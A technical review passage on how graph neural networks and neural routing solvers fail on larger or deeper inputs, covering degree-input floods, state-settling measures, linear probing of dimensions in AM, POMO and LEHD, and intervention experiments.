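The study used two interventions on the trained models to locate the cause. The first set the hidden state to zero every four steps and kept the reached marks. This should prevent the problem if it builds up in the hidden state. The resets repaired five of the six failing models and harmed none of the healthy ones. The sixth, from seed 3, flooded by step 5, so it had little time between resets.

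The second intervention held the degree input at 1.0 for every node, whatever its true degree. This made all six failing models exact on every test set. The degree input therefore sets off the flood, because it takes values almost never seen in training. In training it averaged 0.62, 99% of nodes were at or below 1.38, and a single node had the maximum of 1.88. In the chains of 16-node groups, every node was at or above that maximum.

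The study also gave every node the same degree input and varied it. The higher the value, the sooner the flood came. For seed 13:

| Degree input at every node | First early mark |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | step 48 |
| 1.9 | step 16 |
| 2.5 | step 4 |
| 3.0 | step 2 |

With the true inputs, no model flooded on mazes, where each node has only a few neighbours. When the input was set to 1.9, all six failing models flooded on mazes too and marked at least 90% of nodes early. Changing the input was therefore enough to cause the failure without a dense graph.

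### Counting steps or drifting

Two accounts of the hidden state were plausible. In one, the state counts steps whatever the input, and a high value on the degree input makes the network act on the count. In the other, the state drifts towards "reached" only while the degree input is high. The difference matters for a range audit because keeping the input in range would stop the drift but not the counting.

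The *switch test* distinguishes a drifting state from a counting state. It holds the degree input at a typical value, 1.0, for the first k steps, then restores the true value. Let t be the step at which the model normally floods. A drifting state makes no progress during the first k steps and still needs t more, so it floods at step k + t. A counting state keeps counting during those k steps, so it floods at step t, or at step k + 1 if the count has already passed t when the true input returns.

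Seed 13 normally floods at step 16:

| Steps at the typical input | Drift predicts | Counting predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 | 22 |
| 32 | 48 | 33 | 40 |

In the last row, the model flooded after 8 steps of the true input instead of 16. The 32 typical steps had therefore moved the state as far as 8 steps of the true input would, or about a quarter as far per step. The state moves under both inputs, but much faster when the degree input is high.

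The study scored each model from 0 (drift) to 1 (counting). Under cutoffs set in advance, a score of 0.25 or below meant drift and a score of 0.75 or above meant counting. Of the six failing models, three were drifting, three were in between, and none was counting. Seed 13 scored 0.27, just above the cutoff for drift.

### No warning on the training graphs

None of the study's reported measurements on training graphs showed in advance which six seeds would fail. Those six models matched every hint, and from a quarter of the way through training, every logged training loss in every run was zero to four decimal places. The step-count probe did not distinguish them from the healthy seeds either.

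A range audit would not have identified the failing seeds either. It would have correctly flagged the test graphs' degree inputs as at or beyond the edge of the training range, but it would have done so for all 23 models, 17 of which solved those graphs perfectly. The warning could still justify a stress test.

Varying the degree input did separate the failing models from the healthy ones. The six failing models began to flood at values from 1.4 to 2.0. Of the six healthy models tested, five began at 2.2 to 2.9, and one didn't flood at any value up to 3.0. However, this is an after-the-fact explanation in the terms used earlier, because the experiment used the deep, dense test graphs and was run after the failures were known. The separation is also partly to be expected, because nodes in those graphs have inputs between about 1.9 and 2.25, so a model that floods at 2.0 or below is likely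 to fail on them.

This check could probably become an advance test. According to the study, until the search gets close to a node, the node's state evolves as if the graph had no source. We could therefore remove the source from some training graphs, raise the degree input to the values expected at the target scale, and run the network for a few hundred steps. The network should never mark a node as reached, so any mark would be an error, and we wouldn't need target graphs or an answer key. The study didn't include this test, and it might also fail some good models, because a graph without a source is itself unlike anything in training.

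### Floods that a range audit misses

The next experiment involved training GIN, PGN and RecGNN, three graph networks that come with the SALSA-CLRS benchmark. They have no degree input and merge messages by taking the maximum, which doesn't grow with the number of neighbours. If out-of-range inputs were the only cause of floods, these networks should rarely flood, and the study's prediction was at most one flooding seed of each type.

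Among the seeds that had learned the task on small graphs, 3 of 7 GIN models flooded on the deep, dense chains, as did 1 of 10 PGN models and none of 8 RecGNN models. These floods began at nearly the same step on dense chains and sparse mazes:

| Model | First early mark on chains | First early mark on mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, seed 42 | step 18 | step 18 |
| GIN, seed 43 | step 39 | step 39 |
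| GIN, seed 46 | step 94 | step 94 |
| PGN, seed 46 | step 28 | step 28 |

The figures are medians over the graphs that had an early mark. An audit of the inputs and merged messages would be unlikely to catch the floods, since they also happen in the mazes, which are sparse. On deep graphs, the number of steps is outside the training range for every model, including those that work, so it can't show which models will fail. The study didn't examine the hidden states of these networks, so we don't know whether some value inside them leaves its training range before the flood.

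Testing on deep graphs reveals these failures directly, but the test has to run past the step at which the flood begins, so a larger graph helps only if it is also deeper. GIN seed 42 flooded on 199 of 200 mesh-like graphs with 1,600 nodes from the benchmark's test set, where the search takes about 22 steps on average. It didn't flood on the benchmark's random graphs of the same size, where the search ends after about four steps.

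### Whether the state settles

Since these floods appear only after many steps, measuring how the state changes from step to step may be more informative than measuring how large it gets. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, did this for networks that apply the same block repeatedly, on tasks such as Sudoku, finding reachable nodes and addition. They estimated how fast a small disturbance to the state grows or shrinks, and called a network *settling* if the disturbance shrank by more than about 5% per step, *drifting* if it grew by more than that, and *marginal* otherwise.

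They also prove that settling can make extra steps safe. Suppose the state is a distance μ from the nearest point at which the answer would change, and that its current movement δ shrinks by a factor γ at every step. The total distance it can still travel is

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

If the furthest the state can still move is less than the answer's margin μ, the answer can never change. For example, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the state can move at most another 0.5, so an answer with a margin of 0.6 is final. The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct.

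Of the 164 trained networks that had learned their task, 17 were settling, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when run for up to 128 steps instead of the usual 16. By comparison, 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points. Settling is therefore good evidence that extra steps won't do harm, although the 17 networks came from a limited set of tasks and designs. Failure to settle is a poor predictor of harm, because about 70% of the networks that didn't settle lost no more than 10 points.

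The best measure of this kind had an AUROC of 0.846 on the harder question of whether a network would solve deeper problems than it had trained on. Training accuracy alone scored 0.851, so on this evidence the extra measurement added little as a general predictor. Viakhirev and colleagues restrict these claims to problems of a fixed size that need more steps, and treat larger inputs as a separate question.

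Nobody seems to have tried this measurement on the flooding networks. On ordinary graphs, it might miss the floods that a high degree input sets off, because in all six failing models the typical input moved nodes the search had not yet reached towards "reached" at most a fifth as far as an input of 1.9 did.

### Remedies and the recommended audit

*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* compared several ways to prevent the floods in its main network. The table shows how many of the 23 seeds were not perfect on the deep, dense chains.

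| Change | Failing seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Degree input held at 1.0 after training | 0 |
| Training without the degree input | 0 |
| Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data | 0 |
| Adding 2,000 deep but sparse grids | 1 |
| Training each step separately | 0 |
| Also training from a randomly chosen later step | 5 |
| Training from random starting states | 1 |

Adding 2,000 dense graphs, no deeper than the existing ones, to the training data removed the floods entirely. The researchers had thought it more likely than not that such graphs would leave the floods unchanged. The added graphs also repaired the network on shallow graphs with degree inputs of up to 4.6, about twice the largest value in the added graphs. In this case, then, the training data did not have to cover the whole target range, and an audit that rejected everything beyond the new maximum would have been too strict.

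Training each step separately, so that errors at one step aren't used to adjust earlier steps, is a less reliable remedy. With this training, 10 of 23 seeds still failed when the network summed neighbours' states instead of averaging them, and all 23 failed with a different rule for updating the state. The resulting models also flooded when the degree input was high enough.

The study recommends checking the range of every input and every *aggregate* (a value merged from a node's neighbours) and testing on deep graphs, including dense ones. It also recommends measuring how far from the source the search stays exact. Ordinary node accuracy can be misleading, because always naming a node's lowest-numbered neighbour as its predecessor gets about 54% of nodes right on mazes.

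The experiments with sums show why the audit should include aggregates. A node in the dense chains adds up 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 and a maximum of 15 in training. Among ordinarily trained models without any degree input, 15 of the 23 that used sums failed on those chains, while none that used averages did. Including models trained one step at a time, 25 models with sums failed. When the study rescaled their sums to the equivalent of five neighbours, 8 of them still failed, and at seven neighbours, 12 did. Both values were well inside the training range, so passing a range audit doesn't guarantee that a model will work.

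We can also check a network on target graphs without known answers by holding an input at a typical value. The degree has no effect on the correct result of a breadth-first search, so if the network gives different results with the true degrees and with the input held at 1.0, at least one of them is wrong. For Bellman-Ford, we can halve all the edge lengths and see whether any predecessors change. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both results could be wrong in the same way. The edge lengths also can't shrink too far, since Mirjanić and colleagues' network uses a length of zero to mean no edge, and very short edges could cause other errors.

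## Probing routing models for features that persist at larger sizes

A range audit can show that the numbers inside a network have become unusual, but not what they represent. On a 1,000-city map, a routing model's vectors could stay within their training range but no longer encode the distances between cities. Another approach is to find where a network stores useful information on small maps, then check whether it is in the same place on larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this on AM, POMO and LEHD, and concluded that a model that generalizes keeps such information in the same few *dimensions*, which are the 128 numbers in each city's vector.

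### Distances and short-sighted moves

The study fitted linear probes for two kinds of information that a good solver should have. The distance probe takes the vectors of the current city and of one candidate for the next move, 256 numbers in total, and predicts how far apart the two cities are:

predicted distance = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₅₆h₂₅₆

Its score is R², the share of the variation in distance that the prediction explains. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

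The move probe is meant to detect short-sighted choices. For each map, the researchers computed the best tour with an exact solver and a greedy tour that always goes to the nearest unvisited city, then found a point where the two diverge. In one example, the best tour goes from city 4 to city 3, while the greedy tour goes from city 4 to city 5. The probe receives the two vectors for one of these moves and classifies the move as good or greedy. To rule out ties, the researchers solved the map again with the greedy move forced, then with the good move forbidden. Both tours were longer than the best tour. The score is AUROC, and a classifier given only the length of each move scored 0.64, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

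These are the scores for models trained and tested on 100 cities:

| Vectors used | Distance (R²) | Distance, with products | Good move (AUROC) | Good move, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before any attention layer | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AM, final | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO, final | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD, final | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the columns marked "with products", the probe gets 128 extra inputs, each the product of a number in the current city's vector and the matching number in the candidate's. LEHD appears far better than the other two on the distance probe without these inputs, but AM matches it when they are included.

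This is because AM and POMO fix their vectors before any city is current, so a candidate's vector can't contain its distance from the current city. Their decoders have to compute that distance by multiplying vectors together, which a plain weighted sum can't do. LEHD's decoder has the current city as an input when it updates the candidates, so it can write the distance into their vectors. This applies only to distances from the current city. When Zhang and colleagues probed LEHD for the distance between two candidates, R² was 0.09.

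They also ran the 100-city models on 200-city maps. With products, the move probe scored 0.76 for AM, 0.80 for POMO and 0.86 for LEHD, almost the same as at 100 cities. This order matches the models' performance at 200 cities, as they point out, but the scores were already in that order at 100, so probing the larger maps added nothing to the ranking. The scores also didn't show POMO getting worse, although its gap (with extra search) grows more than tenfold between the two sizes. Performance no longer follows this order on uniform 500-city maps, where POMO does worse than AM when each model builds a single tour.

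Deeper layers contained more information about good moves and slightly less about distance. For example, in LEHD's decoder, the move probe's score rose from 0.73 after the first layer to 0.85 after the sixth, while R² for distance fell from 0.999 to 0.965.

### Ranking the dimensions

High probe scores show that the information is present but not where it is. For this, Zhang and colleagues introduced *coefficient significance probing*, which examines the fitted weights w₁ to w₂₅₆. It has three steps:

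1. Fit the linear probe without the products, so that each weight belongs to one dimension of one city's vector.
2. Test whether each weight differs from zero by more than chance would explain, with a correction for running 256 tests at once.
3. Rank the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights.

They applied this to models trained on 20 cities, fitting one set of probes on 20-city maps and a new set on 100-city maps. The table lists the top five dimensions in order. A "c" marks a dimension of the current city's vector, and unmarked dimensions belong to the candidate's vector. The last column counts the entries that appear in both lists.

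| Model and probe | 20 cities | 100 cities | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM, distance | 54, 41, 101c, 95, 124 | 86, 34c, 22, 54c, 21 | 0 |
| POMO, distance | 89c, 89, 107c, 70, 83 | 89, 80c, 89c, 104c, 24 | 2 |
| LEHD, distance | 31, 69, 64, 97, 30 | 31, 69, 118, 25, 98 | 2 |
| AM, good move | 34c, 61, 55, 109, 106 | 41, 34, 106, 70, 54 | 1 |
| POMO, good move | 53, 89, 62, 110, 7 | 125, 86, 70, 121, 82 | 0 |
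| LEHD, good move | 31, 97, 25, 85, 118c | 31, 97, 126, 30, 42 | 2 |

LEHD kept its top two dimensions, in the same order, for both probes, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with 256 dimensions. AM kept only dimension 106, and its weight changed from negative to positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance suffers when the information in particular dimensions becomes disorganized on larger maps.

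The study treats POMO as a model whose dimensions change, but this is only partly true. POMO lost all five of its dimensions for good moves, but for distance it kept dimension 89 in both vectors, which is as many as LEHD kept.

### What one extra city does

If dimensions become disorganized only when a model fails, then AM and POMO should keep their top dimensions on maps slightly larger than those in training. Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing the 20-city models on 21-city maps. AM kept two of its top five dimensions for distance and three of its top five for good moves, while POMO kept three for distance and two for good moves. They present this as support because both models reuse some dimensions at a size they can handle.

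Much of the turnover appears to be noise. Adding one city hardly changes a map, yet about half of each list changed, and one of AM's two surviving distance weights switched sign. LEHD kept two of five up to 100 cities, which is about what AM and POMO kept after adding a single city. Interpreting any of these counts would require a control that refits the probe on a second batch of 20-city maps. If half of AM's list changed there too, the same amount of change at 21 cities would not be evidence of an effect of size.

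Noise is especially likely for AM and POMO's distance probes. Without products, these explain only 25% and 20% of the variation even on 20-city maps, so their largest weights come from a poor fit.

### How a ranking can change while the information stays

The weights of a linear probe can also move around when nothing important has changed in the network. One cause is correlation between dimensions. Suppose two dimensions always have nearly equal values, and either one would be enough to predict the distance. The probe can put all the weight on one, all of it on the other, or split it, and the predictions will be about the same. Small accidents in the data then decide which dimension ranks first. With a correlation of ρ between two dimensions, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

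1 / (1 − ρ²)

which is about 10 when ρ is 0.95. Zhang and colleagues looked at the correlations between pairs of dimensions and found few strong ones, so this is probably not the main problem. But a dimension can be almost completely predictable from ten others together while having only a weak correlation with each, and a table of pairs doesn't reveal this.

A bigger concern is information that a network spreads over many dimensions. Nothing forces a network to store distance along one of its 128 axes. We could rotate all the vectors by some matrix R and rotate the probe's weights to match, and every prediction would stay the same:

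(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

Rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The information is equally easy to read before and after the rotation, but the two dimensions now have equal weight, so neither ranks first.

Rankings are unstable when weights are tied. A model could store distance equally in 50 of its 128 dimensions, each with a true weight of 0.14. If each estimated weight were off by about 0.02, two probes fitted to separate samples would point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is identical). But estimation errors alone would determine which of the 50 dimensions ranked in each probe's top five, and the two lists would share only 0.5 dimensions on average. The model would look as disorganized as AM even if its representation of distance were perfectly stable.

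LEHD is at the other extreme. Fewer than 20 of its dimensions have strong activations, often with values in the tens, while the values in AM and POMO are spread out and always below 4. So the stability of the top dimensions may mostly measure how concentrated the information is, which may not predict how well a model generalizes.

A fairer test would score the probe fitted on 20-city maps on 100-city maps without refitting it. If the information stayed in the same place in the model's representation, the probe's weights would still work, whichever dimensions ranked first.

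### Two dimensions out of 128

Probing alone can't show that LEHD uses dimensions 31 and 97. Zhang and colleagues therefore also set some numbers in the final vectors of a LEHD model trained on 100 cities to zero, just before the output layer.

| Final vectors | Gap at 100 cities |
|---|---|
| All 128 dimensions | 0.57% |
| Only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
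| All except 31 | 0.90% |
| All except 97 | 1.80% |
| All except 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
| All except 98 and 126 | 0.62% |

The model works almost as well with only dimensions 31 and 97 as with all 128. Removing both adds almost 60 percentage points to the gap, while removing 31 alone adds 0.33 and removing 97 alone adds 1.23. Each can largely substitute for the other, so someone who removed one dimension at a time might have dismissed both. Dimension 98 has large values and 126 had a large probe weight, but removing both does little, so neither large values nor a large weight is enough to show that a dimension matters.

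It is less surprising than it looks that two dimensions are enough. According to Luo and colleagues, LEHD's output layer gives each candidate a single score, which is a weighted sum of its final vector:

score of city i = w · hᵢ

The weights w are the same for every city, step and map. The choice depends only on the weighted sum, so if we rotated the vectors until the first axis pointed along w, keeping that one dimension would reproduce every decision. The experiment shows that two of the 128 terms dominate this sum. It doesn't show that LEHD solves the problem in two dimensions, because the earlier layers still used the full vectors.

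This fixed output layer may also explain why the dimensions persist. A probe for good moves has nearly the same task as the output layer, so it will tend to find the output weights, which can't change with the size of the map. AM has no such fixed direction, because its decoder multiplies each candidate's vector by a context vector that depends on the map and the current city. The importance of a given dimension therefore changes from step to step. If this explanation is right, LEHD should keep its top dimensions for good moves and AM should lose them, whether or not either model generalizes.

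The same two dimensions continued to be enough on larger maps:

| Cities | All 128 dimensions | Only 31 and 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.86% | 0.93% |
| 500 | 1.56% | 1.81% |
| 1,000 | 3.17% | 3.56% |

This is good evidence that LEHD makes its choices through the same two dimensions at every size. But its gap at 1,000 cities is more than five times its gap at 100, even though those dimensions remain fully intact. Whatever goes wrong at larger sizes changes the values in those dimensions rather than their location, so checking their location would miss it.

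Dimensions 31 and 97 came first in the ranking for a model trained on 20 cities, and they are also the crucial pair in the model trained on 100. This match is puzzling because the numbering of dimensions is arbitrary, so two networks trained independently would agree on a pair only about once in 8,000 times. Shared starting weights could explain it. So could using the same trained model in both experiments, but then LEHD's step from 20 to 100 cities wouldn't have gone beyond its training size.

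### A penalty that encourages fewer dimensions

If relying on few dimensions helps LEHD generalize, encouraging this in training should help more. Zhang and colleagues retrained LEHD on 100-city maps with a penalty that pushes the numbers in the final vectors towards zero. They tested four strengths of the penalty on random maps and on the practical maps of TSPLIB.

| Penalty strength | 100 cities | 200 cities | 1,000 cities | TSPLIB |
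|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 0.86% | 3.17% | 5.26% |
| 0.000001 | 0.58% | 0.88% | 2.87% | 4.94% |
| 0.00001 | 0.57% | 0.86% | 2.93% | 4.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.57% | 0.73% | 2.97% | 5.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.57% | 0.82% | 3.05% | 8.61% |

All four penalties reduced the gap at 1,000 cities, and the three weaker ones also improved results on TSPLIB. The strongest made TSPLIB results much worse, a problem that appeared only when the layout of the cities changed. With that penalty, the model's gap was the same as the original model's at 100 cities and slightly smaller at 200 and 1,000 random cities.

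The pattern doesn't support the theory very well. At 1,000 cities the weakest penalty did best, and the benefit shrank steadily as the penalty grew. If concentration caused the improvement, stronger penalties should have helped more, at least up to a point. The differences are also small. The choice of test maps alone changed the original LEHD's gap at 1,000 cities by 0.08 points, and retraining with a new seed could easily add more variation. Training with several seeds at each strength would show whether the 0.3-point improvement is real. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't recommend the penalty for all models.

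### What reused dimensions can predict

Dimension reuse can't forecast failure in advance, because the study measured it by fitting new probes on the larger maps. For the distance probe, it could serve as a target-input check, since distances can be computed from the coordinates without solving the larger problems. But POMO kept as many of its top five dimensions as LEHD on that probe, so the count doesn't distinguish the two models.

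The move probe separates LEHD from the others more clearly, but it requires optimal tours at the target size. Solving the 10,000 maps took one to two hours with 20 cities each and two to three days with 100. Anyone who has those tours can run the model on the same maps and measure its optimality gap directly, which is easier and more informative than refitting a probe.

The evidence also comes from only three models. A feature that picks one of the three at random will pick the best one a third of the time. A random ranking of all three will be correct one time in six, while with a fourth model it would be correct one time in 24. The study also had several measures that could have agreed with performance, including two probes, their scores with and without products, and the ranked lists, so the chance that at least one would agree by luck was higher than a third.

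LEHD also differs from AM and POMO in both architecture and training. In the study, a POMO model trained on solved examples had nearly the same probe scores as the usual POMO model, which suggests that the scores depend more on architecture than on training method. The study didn't report ranked dimensions for the version trained on solved examples.

*Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) explains the poor results of heavy encoders on larger maps in much the same way as Luo and colleagues, and the explanation doesn't involve particular dimensions. The paper also reports that POMO did almost as well on a problem when its vectors came from a larger problem, which counts against the idea that POMO's vectors become disorganized as soon as the map grows.

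Vehicle routing is a counterexample to the link between reuse and generalization. Zhang and colleagues trained further probes on AM and LEHD models for 20 customers, then refitted the probes at 100 customers. One probe predicts the combined demand of two customers, and the other predicts whether a good solution puts them on the same route.

| Probe | AM, in both top fives | LEHD, in both top fives |
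|---|---|---|
| Combined demand | 4 | 2 |
| Same route | 1 | 0 |

Here AM reuses more dimensions than LEHD. On the same-route probe, which is closer to a solver's decisions, LEHD reused none. By the rule drawn from the travelling salesperson results, we would expect LEHD to do badly on larger vehicle routing problems. But a LEHD model trained on 100 customers had a gap of only about 4% at 1,000. That isn't the same trained model as the one in the table, so the contradiction is not conclusive, but the rule clearly can't be applied to a new problem without retesting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the route information becomes disorganized in both models, and that the probe scores for vehicle routing don't track performance.

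A better experiment would hold the architecture fixed and vary how well the model generalizes. Luo and colleagues left out normalization, which rescales values inside the attention layers, because they found that LEHD generalizes better without it. Researchers could train 20 LEHD models with normalization and 20 without, freeze each model's probes at 100 cities, and apply them at 200. If the drop in probe score predicted each model's gap at 1,000 cities better than its gap at 200 did, that would be good evidence that the drop is a useful internal check. If the models with normalization generalized badly but kept their top dimensions just as reliably, reuse would be a property of the architecture.

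### Features found without choosing them in advance

Something other than distance and short-sightedness may be what breaks at larger sizes. Narad and colleagues didn't have to choose such properties beforehand, because they fitted a sparse autoencoder to a 100-city solver. They trained it on vectors from 100,000 maps, and it could reconstruct those vectors almost perfectly.

To interpret a feature, they overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by how active the feature was. Besides the boundary and cluster features, they found separators, which divided the map along a straight or curved line. Similar features appeared in several training runs. However, they chose the autoencoder's settings from 24 combinations partly by how interpretable the features looked, so the final set was more likely to look meaningful.

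All the maps came from the same source as the solver's training data. Narad and colleagues planned to test in future work which features persist, shift or disappear on maps of 50 to 500 cities and in other layouts. We can't yet infer anything from their results about failure at larger sizes.

Such a test would have to define what it means for a feature to persist, because the geometry of the map also changes with size. In a square of random cities, about 12 out of 100 are on the convex hull, compared with about 18 out of 1,000. A perfect boundary feature would be active for about 12% of cities on the small map and under 2% on the large one, so a drop in its average activity wouldn't mean it had failed. With ten times as many cities in the same square, every area is as crowded as a dense cluster was in training. A feature that responds to absolute density would be active almost everywhere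 and no longer pick out clusters, but one that measures density relative to the rest of the map would still work. Plotting a feature's activity on a few large maps would distinguish these cases without requiring any solved tours.

### Better solvers and more useful vectors

Another idea is to use probes to measure how much a network has learned in general. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026), in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*, tested whether probes could predict the answers to two questions from the vectors of a solver that never trained on them. The first question is which city to drop from a 100-city route to shorten it the most. The second is which link in the best tour would lengthen the route the most if it became unusable, for instance because a road closed. Computing the correct answers requires solving each map about a hundred more times, once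 for each city or link removed.

The study used linear probes and more powerful Transformer-based probes, and repeated the tests on an untrained solver. The table shows how often the top choice was right.

| Method | City to drop | Link to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, untrained solver | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Linear probe, trained solver | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| Transformer probe, untrained solver | 50.3% | 22.0% |
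| Transformer probe, trained solver | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Simple geometric rule | 44.0% | 54.0% |

Training puts useful information into the vectors, but a powerful probe can get half the answers right on the first question even from an untrained network. On the second question, a rule that looks for the shortest detour through one other city beats every probe.

Probes generally became more accurate as the solver improved. Across saved versions of solvers of three sizes, the rank correlation between route quality and probe accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.90, depending on the question and the type of probe. Much of this correlation is probably because both improve during training. Within the smallest solver, one of the four correlations was −0.45. Route quality was measured on 100-city maps, the training size, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that probes can predict what happens on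 larger maps.

The relationship is weaker between architectures. A revised version of the paper compared seven solvers by how often the best city to drop was among a probe's top five choices. From the published figures, the rank correlation between this measure and route quality is about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with seven models. LEHD came last at 40%, behind AM at 60% and POMO at 70%, even though it copes best with larger maps. Narad and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to LEHD because they probed its single encoder layer, while most of its computation happens in the decoder. The scores are also imprecise because each test used only ten maps. In the revised paper, probe accuracy also differed between solvers that build routes of similar quality but had different amounts of supervised training. So a probe score depends on a model's architecture and training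 history as well as on how good it is.

The revised version also includes one of the few comparisons between sizes, on maps with real road distances. These are the rates at which the best stop to drop was in the top five choices:

| Method | 100 stops | 500 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on the solver's vectors alone | 69.8% | 25.0% |
| Network given only hand-made features | 30.9% | 34.1% |
| Rule that skips the stop and joins its neighbours | 65.5% | 19.5% |

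At 100 stops, the solver's vectors are more than twice as useful as the hand-made features, but at 500 they are less useful. The performance of the simple rule, which involves no network, falls just as sharply, so the decline doesn't show that the network's internal information breaks down with size. With five times as many stops, more of them are nearly tied as the best one to remove. The answers treated as correct are also less reliable, because they come from a heuristic limited to 20 seconds per removal.

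Askari and colleagues also report that probes for the moves a model will make several steps later do much worse on AM and POMO than on LEHD, especially on larger maps. This agrees with how the models generalize, but the comparison uses the same three models as before.

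## Identifying a routing model's strategy and testing it by intervention

A probe can show what information a network contains, but not what procedure the network follows when it builds a route. The procedure could be more useful for forecasting, because we can sometimes work out how a procedure will perform on larger maps. Take a simple hand-written rule that divides the unit square into vertical strips, then goes up one strip and down the next, visiting cities in the order it reaches them. With n random cities and strips of width w, the up-and-down travel adds up to about 1/w. The sideways travel adds up to about nw/3, because two random points in a strip are on average w/3 apart sideways. A rough overestimate of the tour's length is therefore

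length ≈ 1/w + nw/3

The best strip width is √(3/n), where n is the number of cities, so the strips should get narrower as n grows. If they do, the tour stays about the same percentage longer than the optimum at every size. If the rule keeps the width that suits 100 cities, its tours are an estimated 34% longer than with the best width at 500 cities, and 74% longer at 1,000. Someone who found this rule in a network would need to know whether the strip width depends on the number of cities before they could forecast its results at 1,000 cities.

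### Sweeps and dips

Askari and colleagues looked for such procedures in AM, POMO and LEHD. They began with two measurements on finished tours, which require neither the network's internals nor a reference route. The first sorts the cities into layers by repeatedly removing those on the convex hull of the cities that remain. It counts a dip each time the tour leaves the outermost band of layers, gets more than halfway to the innermost layer and comes back. The second measures the direction from the starting city to the current one, relative to the tour's first move, and averages it over many maps at each step.

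On average, POMO's tours turned clockwise around the starting city, AM's turned anticlockwise, and LEHD's had no preferred direction. AM and POMO also dipped much more often than LEHD, and the difference grew with map size. L2C-Insert, a solver that can insert a new city anywhere in the partial tour, resembled LEHD in both respects. Askari and colleagues conclude that AM and POMO apply a rigid pattern to every map, while LEHD adapts to where the cities are.

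The turning direction is weak evidence of rigidity, because a tour has the same length in reverse. A perfect solver could always go clockwise and turn as steadily as POMO, or pick a direction at random and show no preference on average. In vehicle routing, AM's preference is mildly clockwise instead, so the direction may be an accident of training. The dips more plausibly waste distance, but even the best tour has to visit the centre, so a dip isn't necessarily a mistake.

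### POMO retrained on clustered maps

To find out whether the pattern comes from the training data, Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps. The new version completed its dips inside one cluster before moving to the next, and kept its turning direction within each cluster. These are the optimality gaps of both versions:

| Cities | Uniform maps, original | Uniform maps, retrained | Clustered maps, original | Clustered maps, retrained |
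|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 4.2% | 7.8% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| 500 | 34.0% | 24.6% | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | 37.0% | 66.4% | 37.4% |

The training data therefore changed where POMO applied its pattern but did not remove it. Within single clusters, the retrained version dipped more than the original, yet it did better with 500 cities on all seven layouts tested. This rules out the simplest forecast, that more dipping means worse results on large maps.

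The table also shows that stress tests can mislead. At 200 cities, twice the training size, the retrained version was worse on six of the seven layouts, so a test at that size would have favoured the wrong version for 500 cities.

### Reading several moves ahead

The next question was whether the networks plan. Askari and colleagues trained linear probes on each candidate city's vector to predict which city the model itself would visit h steps later. Each probe gives every unvisited city a score,

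score of city i = w · rᵢ + b

where rᵢ is the city's vector, and predicts the city with the highest score. The table shows how often the prediction was right for the fifth of LEHD's six decoder layers. The last column covers only the moments when LEHD's next move was not to the nearest unvisited city.

| Steps ahead | 50 cities | 100 cities | 500 cities | 500 cities, nearest city skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
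| 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 86.0% | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 58.1% | 43.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 32.9% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 17.4% |

The probes score much lower for AM and POMO starting at the second step. One step ahead, they are nearly perfect for all three models, but this is uninformative because all three compute their next choice with a similar weighted sum. Askari and colleagues compare LEHD to a controller that plans several steps, carries out the first, and then plans again.

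The control in the last column doesn't fully rule out a probe that just picks nearby cities. When LEHD skips the nearest city, it will often visit that city soon afterwards, so distance alone could still produce many correct guesses at two or three steps. A probe given only the distances between cities would be a better control.

These probes predict the model's own moves, so scoring them doesn't require solving the maps. They could therefore serve as a target-input check, unlike the probes for good moves in the work of Zhang and colleagues, which need optimal tours. Accuracy is nearly the same at 50 and 100 cities, both within LEHD's training range, and clearly lower at 500. But a 500-city map has more plausible cities near each point, so prediction gets harder even if the network plans equally well. Nobody has tested whether accuracy drops more in models, or on maps, with worse routes.

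### Steering towards a different route

To test whether LEHD uses this information about later moves, Askari and colleagues ran an experiment on 100-city maps in four steps:

1. Find the model's first and second choices for the next city, a and a′.
2. Force the model to go to a′, let it continue, and record the cities it visits two to five steps ahead.
3. Return to the original position and edit the vectors of those later cities, leaving a and a′ alone.
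4. Measure how much the model's preference for a′ over a has changed.

The edit moves each vector along the probe's weights:

new r = r + α w / ‖w‖²

Because w · w = ‖w‖², this raises the probe's score for that city by α. The preference is the output score of a′ minus that of a, and raising it by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing a′ over a by about 2.7.

With α = 5, the edits moved LEHD's preference towards a′. Edits of the same size in random directions did not change its decision, and neither did edits to cities elsewhere on the route. In vehicle routing, the edits also had a larger average effect than either control.

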